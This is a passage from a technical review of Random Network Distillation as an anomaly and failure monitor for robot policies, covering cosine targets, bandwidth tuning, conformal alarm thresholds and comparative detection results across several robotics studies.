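where $I_0$ is a standard function (the modified Bessel function of order zero) that equals 1 at zero and grows rapidly. The error is 0.015 for $\alpha=2$, 0.21 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha=0.5$. Since a very wide predictor's output depends on the target only through such a weighted sum, it cannot have a lower expected score. A bandwidth of half the radius thus guarantees a high score in the middle, but a bandwidth of twice the radius guarantees almost nothing.

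With the new target, the formula of Zanger and colleagues now gives an expected score in the wide limit equal to the ordinary ensemble variance, which comes from the predictor's random initialization, plus the cross-kernel residual variance for the cosine target. This sum equals the variance of an ensemble in which each member has its own fixed random wave added to its output, like the random priors of Osband and colleagues. The members' outputs then differ in the middle because their waves differ there.

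In Jeong and colleagues' plots of rings, spirals and similar shapes, distributional RND separated covered regions from empty ones more clearly than plain RND did, but it still missed holes and gaps. Four covariance functions worked about equally well, so the exact form of the function seems to matter less than having a correlation that fades with distance.

The cosine target also needs little memory and computation. With two inputs and 64 outputs, it stores 192 numbers instead of a target network's 8,512. Including the predictor, the total is 8,704 for the cosine version, 17,024 for plain RND and 70,752 for Distributional RND with ten targets. Evaluating the target takes one matrix multiplication and a cosine for each output.

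### Results in reinforcement learning

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard dataset collection for offline reinforcement learning, using the score to penalize unfamiliar actions. They used ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes each. ReBRAC, in the table, is an established offline method that uses no ensemble.

| Method | Locomotion, 18 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
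| ReBRAC | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| RND with cosine target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The cosine target beat plain RND on all 18 locomotion datasets and Distributional RND on 13. Its largest gain over both was on a walking robot's mixed recordings, where it scored 101.7 against 88.7 and 91.0.

Using the higher scores first reported for this offline version of RND as the baseline reduces the gain on locomotion from 5.3 points to 2.6 and eliminates the gain on the mazes.

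They tested the score as a bonus for online exploration, running five seeds on four Atari games and four tasks for Fetch, a simulated robot arm. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with this bonus kept improving after the others had levelled off. It improved earlier on *Venture* and *Freeway* but had no clear lead on *Frogger*. With the arm, it was the only agent to push an object to its goal in 80% of attempts within the training budget, and it had the best final result at picking up and placing an object. It was also the fastest to learn to reach a point. In the sliding task, it learned faster at first, but all the methods finished at about the same level.

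Like other results from reinforcement learning, these are only indirect evidence of how well a monitor would work. Jeong and colleagues show the separation of normal from unfamiliar inputs only in plots of two-dimensional data and report no AUROC. They did not test the cosine target on the blurred photographs or house numbers on which plain RND failed, and they list high-dimensional images as a subject for further study.

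### Setting the bandwidth

A bandwidth $\alpha$ small enough for the monitor to detect a hole can also make it flag normal inputs. With a single training point, the score at distance $r$ is at least $1-\exp(-r^2/\alpha^2)$. For a new normal observation 0.1 away from that point, this minimum is 0.01 with $\alpha=1$ but 0.63 with $\alpha=0.1$. More training points nearby would lower the minimum, but the bandwidth should still be large compared with the gaps between neighbouring benign observations and small compared with the holes the monitor must detect. If the benign data are so sparse that the gaps are about as large as the holes, no bandwidth meets both conditions.

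Performance depends noticeably on the choice of $\alpha$. On three datasets recorded from robots acting at random, the average score was 23.3 with $\alpha=0.5$, 25.8 with $\alpha=1$ and 27.4 with $\alpha=2$. On the Fetch tasks, however, agents took 76% longer to reach a 50% success rate with $\alpha=2$ than with $\alpha=1$. For the main results, Jeong and colleagues chose the bandwidth and the penalty weight separately for each dataset, from 15 combinations on locomotion and 160 on the mazes. The chosen bandwidths ranged from 1 to 3 on locomotion and from 0.001 to 0.1 on the mazes. Picking the best of many settings tends to make a method look somewhat better than it is, though earlier RND methods were also tuned for each dataset.

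A simpler rule uses only the data. One standardises every input dimension, finds the median distance $r_{\text{med}}$ between pairs of observations, and tries $r_{\text{med}}/2$, $r_{\text{med}}/3$ and $r_{\text{med}}/5$. On 10 of 17 locomotion datasets, $r_{\text{med}}/2$ performed about as well as the best bandwidth from the full search, and on all 17 at least one of the three values did. With 23 independent inputs, the median distance would be about 6.8 and half of it 3.4, so a bandwidth of 1 is not comparable to the same value in a two-dimensional plot. Anyone reusing published values should check the code, because an appendix to the paper defines the Gaussian covariance with a 4 where the main text has a 2.

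A monitor's operator can apply this rule without any recorded failures, but still needs a test to choose among the three values. The operator could score averages of two dissimilar benign observations, since the average of two opposite points on the circle is its centre. This is only a rough check, because some of these averages may be normal.

Noise adds a further difficulty. Suppose an observation contains $q$ noisy inputs with standard deviation $s$. Jeong and colleagues show that the target's average correlation between two observations of the same underlying state is

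$$\left(1+\frac{2s^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

With 100 noisy inputs and $s=0.1$, this is 0.78 for $\alpha=2$, 0.37 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.02 for $\alpha=0.5$. At the smallest bandwidth, two readings of an unchanged scene have almost unrelated target values, so the monitor may raise an alarm on ordinary sensor noise. The cosine target therefore doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem and can make it worse.

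A designer who knows which inputs are noisy can give those a large bandwidth and keep a small one for the rest. Repeated recordings of the same scene would help identify the noisy inputs.

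## Choosing an alarm threshold, tested on robot failures

RND's distance has no natural cut-off, and its scale changes even when the same detector is retrained from new random weights. Ranking each new distance against those of a calibration set of held-out benign observations solves this.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with ranks alone, gives the threshold. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ calibration scores from smallest to largest, and takes as $\tau$ the score in position

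$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 benign scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, $k=100\times 0.95=95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

A new benign observation brings the number of scores to 100. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%.

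This argument holds regardless of the detector's quality. Random scores would also give a 5% false-alarm rate, but they would catch only 5% of the anomalies.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the rule needs at least 19 calibration scores. With 19, $k=19$ and the threshold is the largest score. With 18, $k$ is still 19, but there is no 19th score, so no finite threshold can guarantee that rate. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for any one set may be higher or lower. The standard deviation of the true rate across sets is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 scores and 4.8 with 19. With 19 scores, about one threshold in seven has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

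### Many checks in one run

A robot's monitor computes a new distance at every step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each step has a 1% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63 .$$

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 5%, each step would need a rate of about 0.05%, and the conformal rule would then require nearly 2,000 independent scores. Real steps are not independent, because consecutive camera images look alike. This usually makes the chance of a false alarm during the run lower than 63%, but by an unknown amount.

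The usual solution is to treat the whole run as one observation. The operator records the highest distance in each successful calibration run and applies the conformal rule to these peaks. A new run raises an alarm only if its peak exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the entire run. The calibration set then needs 99 runs instead of 99 images.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrate on 19 successful runs per task, the smallest set that works at 5%, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks.

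### Thresholds that change over time

A single threshold has to be higher than the largest distance in a normal run. Suppose the average distance in successful runs is 2 while a robot arm approaches an object, 8 during the grasp and 3 during the lift. A constant threshold of 10 avoids false alarms during a typical grasp, but it misses a distance of 7 during the approach, when such a value is very unusual.

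A time-varying band follows the normal course of a run. One part of the calibration runs gives the average distance $\mu_t$ at each step $t$. For every run $j$ in the other part, one computes the largest excess over this average,

$$R_j=\max_t \frac{d_j(t)-\mu_t}{s(t)} ,$$

where $d_j(t)$ is the run's distance at step $t$ and $s(t)$ sets the relative width of the band. The conformal rule applied to the values $R_j$ gives a number $h$, and the threshold is $\tau_t=\mu_t+h\,s(t)$. If $h\,s(t)=2$ throughout, the thresholds in the example are 4, 10 and 5, and the monitor catches the distance of 7 during the approach. Because $R_j$ is a maximum over time, the guarantee again covers the whole run.

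Xu and colleagues use either a constant $s(t)$ or one that is larger where successful runs differ more from one another. Their appendix prints the numerator as $\mu_t-d_j(t)$, which would measure drops below the average. Römer and colleagues use the absolute difference, which gives a valid but slightly more cautious upper limit.

A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each step instead of using the maximum score over a run. It reacts sooner but doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate for the whole run, because a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step can become a 63% chance over 100 independent steps.

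All time-varying thresholds assume that successful runs have similar timing. If a robot misses an object and grasps it on the second attempt, the rest of the run happens later than usual, and normal distances can exceed the limits for those steps. Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold when the data contain several ways of completing a task with different timing.

### Which runs to calibrate on

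A robotics team often has human demonstrations before its policy has made any runs, so calibrating on them would save work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports trying this with STAC, a detector that measures how much a policy's successive plans disagree. The detector flagged successful runs as failures, which the paper attributes to the policy's larger errors in situations it reaches through its own actions. For the main tests, the researchers instead collected 50 successful policy runs per simulated setting and removed those in which the robot moved unacceptably, for example with jitter.

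The bias can also go the other way. In Huang and colleagues' tests of their own detector, the median peak score was 2.2% to 8.4% lower on successful policy runs than on demonstrations, so a threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high. Calibrating on the policy's own runs avoids both errors.

The calibration runs should also be separate from the predictor's training data. A predictor has unusually small errors on observations it has trained on, so a threshold set from those errors is too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires separate sets, but they used the same runs for both because this worked well in their experiments and let them collect fewer runs.

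The hardest condition to meet is that future runs resemble the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) says this condition is often violated in robotics. It reports that including deliberately altered situations in both training and calibration can improve failure detection under changed conditions, though its detector uses the policy's internal activations instead of RND.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues tested RND in FAIL-Detect, a system that learns a score from successful demonstrations and uses successful policy runs to set a time-varying band for that score. The policies in the tests learn by imitating people. They plan several actions ahead, execute the first few, then plan again.

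The two RND networks receive the last two observations, made up of image features and the robot's state, together with the planned actions. The score is the squared L2 distance between their outputs. In simulation, the networks had the same architecture as the policy but were a quarter of its size. On the real robots, Xu and colleagues made them as large as the policy to improve performance.

They compared RND with eight other scores. Their own, logpZO, learns to transform observations into Gaussian noise and measures the squared length of the resulting vector, which should be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. A related score, lopO, estimates the probability density of the observation itself. NatPN and DER learn to estimate uncertainty about a predicted distribution. CFM measures how curved the path from observation to noise is, and SPARC measures how smooth the planned motion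 is. The other two were STAC and the PCA-kmeans cluster distance described earlier.

The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two robot arms and assembling a frame. In half of the settings, the camera moved up by 10 cm during the run. With the main type of policy, each task had 1,000 test runs under normal conditions and 2,000 with the camera shift. In the hardware tests, two arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, with at most 50 test runs per setting.

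Each setting gave two comparisons, one by balanced accuracy and one by weighted accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate on failed runs and the pass rate on successful ones. Weighted accuracy is $\beta$ times the detection rate plus $1-\beta$ times the pass rate, where $\beta$ is the share of successful runs, so detection counts for more when failures are rare. On the can task, where 98% of normal runs succeeded, a detector that flagged every run would have a weighted accuracy of 0.98.

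| Score | Simulation: in top three | Simulation: best | Hardware: in top three | Hardware: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 of 16 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| RND | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| STAC | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | not tested | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

In simulation, logpZO took 9 of 16 first places according to a figure caption, or 10 according to the main text. RND usually came second and rarely first. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO did especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND balanced the two kinds of error better. The best score for each case reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware, so even an operator who knew which score to use would face many errors.

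RND typically raised its alarm before a successful run would have finished, but it was among the three fastest methods in only three of eight simulated settings. STAC usually raised its alarm too late to be useful. It was too slow to use on the real robots because sampling 256 plans at every step took 1.45 seconds, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds or less.

Thresholds set under normal conditions worked in simulation even after the camera moved. On the real robots, they often failed when the scene changed, such as when the towel was crumpled and an unfamiliar spatula lay beside it. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues found that successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggested that some should perhaps count as failures.

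They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene. This accounts for the change, but someone has to collect new runs for every new setting. The bands for the changed scenes used only 13 or 14 runs to set their width, fewer than the 19 that a 5% guarantee requires.

The learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. A monitor that depends mainly on the gripper could fail to flag a visible hazard, so a designer should test image changes and robot-state changes separately.

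### FIPER

Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, combines RND with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Its RND networks take embeddings from the policy's frozen image encoder, which worked significantly better than using raw images. The target has four fully connected layers, with 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units before the output. The predictor starts with the same three hidden layers, then adds layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units. The score is the L2 distance between the two networks' outputs, summed over a sliding window.

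The predictor has more than 20 million weights, but the training sets are small, with 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. In one real task, pushing a chair under a table, runs averaged eight steps, so the training set had about 80 observations.

FIPER's other signal is action-chunk entropy. At every step the policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative plans. For each future moment, the program divides space into cells and computes

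$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that put the robot's hand in cell $c$. It then adds up the results over the plan. If half of 32 plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, each group in one cell, the entropy at that moment is 1 bit. If every plan ends up in a different cell, it is 5 bits. The variance could be large in both cases, although in the left-or-right case the policy has two clear options.

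FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds at the same time. This rule cannot cause more false alarms than either signal alone, so it keeps the conformal guarantee. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with detection time as a fraction of the longest allowed run.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
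| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| RND alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| RND and entropy | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

RND alone warned early but flagged more than half of the successful runs. Adding it to entropy raised balanced accuracy by four points, mainly by removing false alarms. Most of that gain came from the chair task, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96 on only 20 test runs. On the three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 test runs each, adding RND changed accuracy by at most one point.

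Römer and colleagues chose each detector's window length and threshold type by its performance across these same tasks, which an operator without recorded failures could not do. The combined detector did best with separate thresholds for each step, which have no guarantee for the whole run. With a conformal band, it was equally accurate but detected only 72% of failures, with a 16% false alarm rate. That rate is still well above the 1% to 10% targets, partly because the test included successful runs under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. When either of the two signals could trigger an alarm, using separate thresholds for each step caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

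### Tests on surgical and general-purpose robots

Huang and colleagues tested an adaptation of FIPER's RND component on four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, using 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs. RND detected 25.0% of the failures with 1.2% false alarms using a fixed camera, and 42.2% with 2.5% false alarms using a camera at the instrument's wrist. Their own detector, which checks whether a short sequence of images fits the robot's commands, detected 95.6% with the wrist camera, also with 2.5% false alarms.

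The threshold explains part of RND's low detection rate. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, RND's detection rates rose to 48.8% and 57.8%. Time-varying bands made little difference. The test also ignored alarms before the annotated start of a failure, so early warnings did not count as detections.

General-purpose policies, which follow written instructions, pose another difficulty because they are often given tasks that are new to the detector. *SAFE* (2025) tested RND on several of these policies in simulation. RND's average AUROC was 0.746 on tasks from its training set and 0.660 on new tasks. For one policy, it fell to 0.469 on new tasks, slightly worse than guessing. A nearest-neighbour score using cosine distance averaged 0.813 on training tasks and 0.739 on new ones. The paper's own detector scored up to 0.780 on new tasks,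 but it learns from recorded failures as well as successes.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that a change in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of failure for such policies. They instead measure disagreement within a small ensemble of policies and report overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

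### Unfamiliar situations and failing robots

A large RND distance is evidence that an observation is unfamiliar, but a robot can succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones.

In the spill-cleaning task of Xu and colleagues, the training data contained only white and grey towels. One of their policies still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs with a green towel. An alarm triggered by the towel's colour would have correctly detected novelty, but as a prediction of failure it would have been wrong in most runs.

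In the surgical tests, RND detected none of the ten failures in which the camera froze and kept repeating an ordinary image, from either view. It also missed all 20 runs in which the needle slipped in the gripper. The frozen image was still familiar, and a slipping needle can look normal in every frame even though its movement is wrong. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for simple sensor faults such as a frozen camera.

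RND scores are still related to failure. Römer and colleagues found that the scores were higher, on average, in failed runs under normal conditions than in successful runs under changed ones. But on the task of pushing a T-shaped block, where the policy failed 60% of the time even under normal conditions, RND's balanced accuracy was only 0.55.

A successful run has a 95% probability of staying inside a 95% conformal band. *SAFE* treats a score outside this band as grounds for declaring a failure with 95% nominal confidence, but the probability that a flagged run will fail also depends on how common failures are and what fraction of them the detector catches.

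If 100 out of 1,000 runs failed, RND alone would flag 89 of the failures and 495 of the 900 successes, based on the average rates from the FIPER tests. Only 15% of its alarms would therefore precede a failure, compared with 23% for RND and entropy together. Based on the wrist-camera rates from the surgical tests, about 65% of RND's alarms would be correct, but it would miss 58 of the 100 failures.
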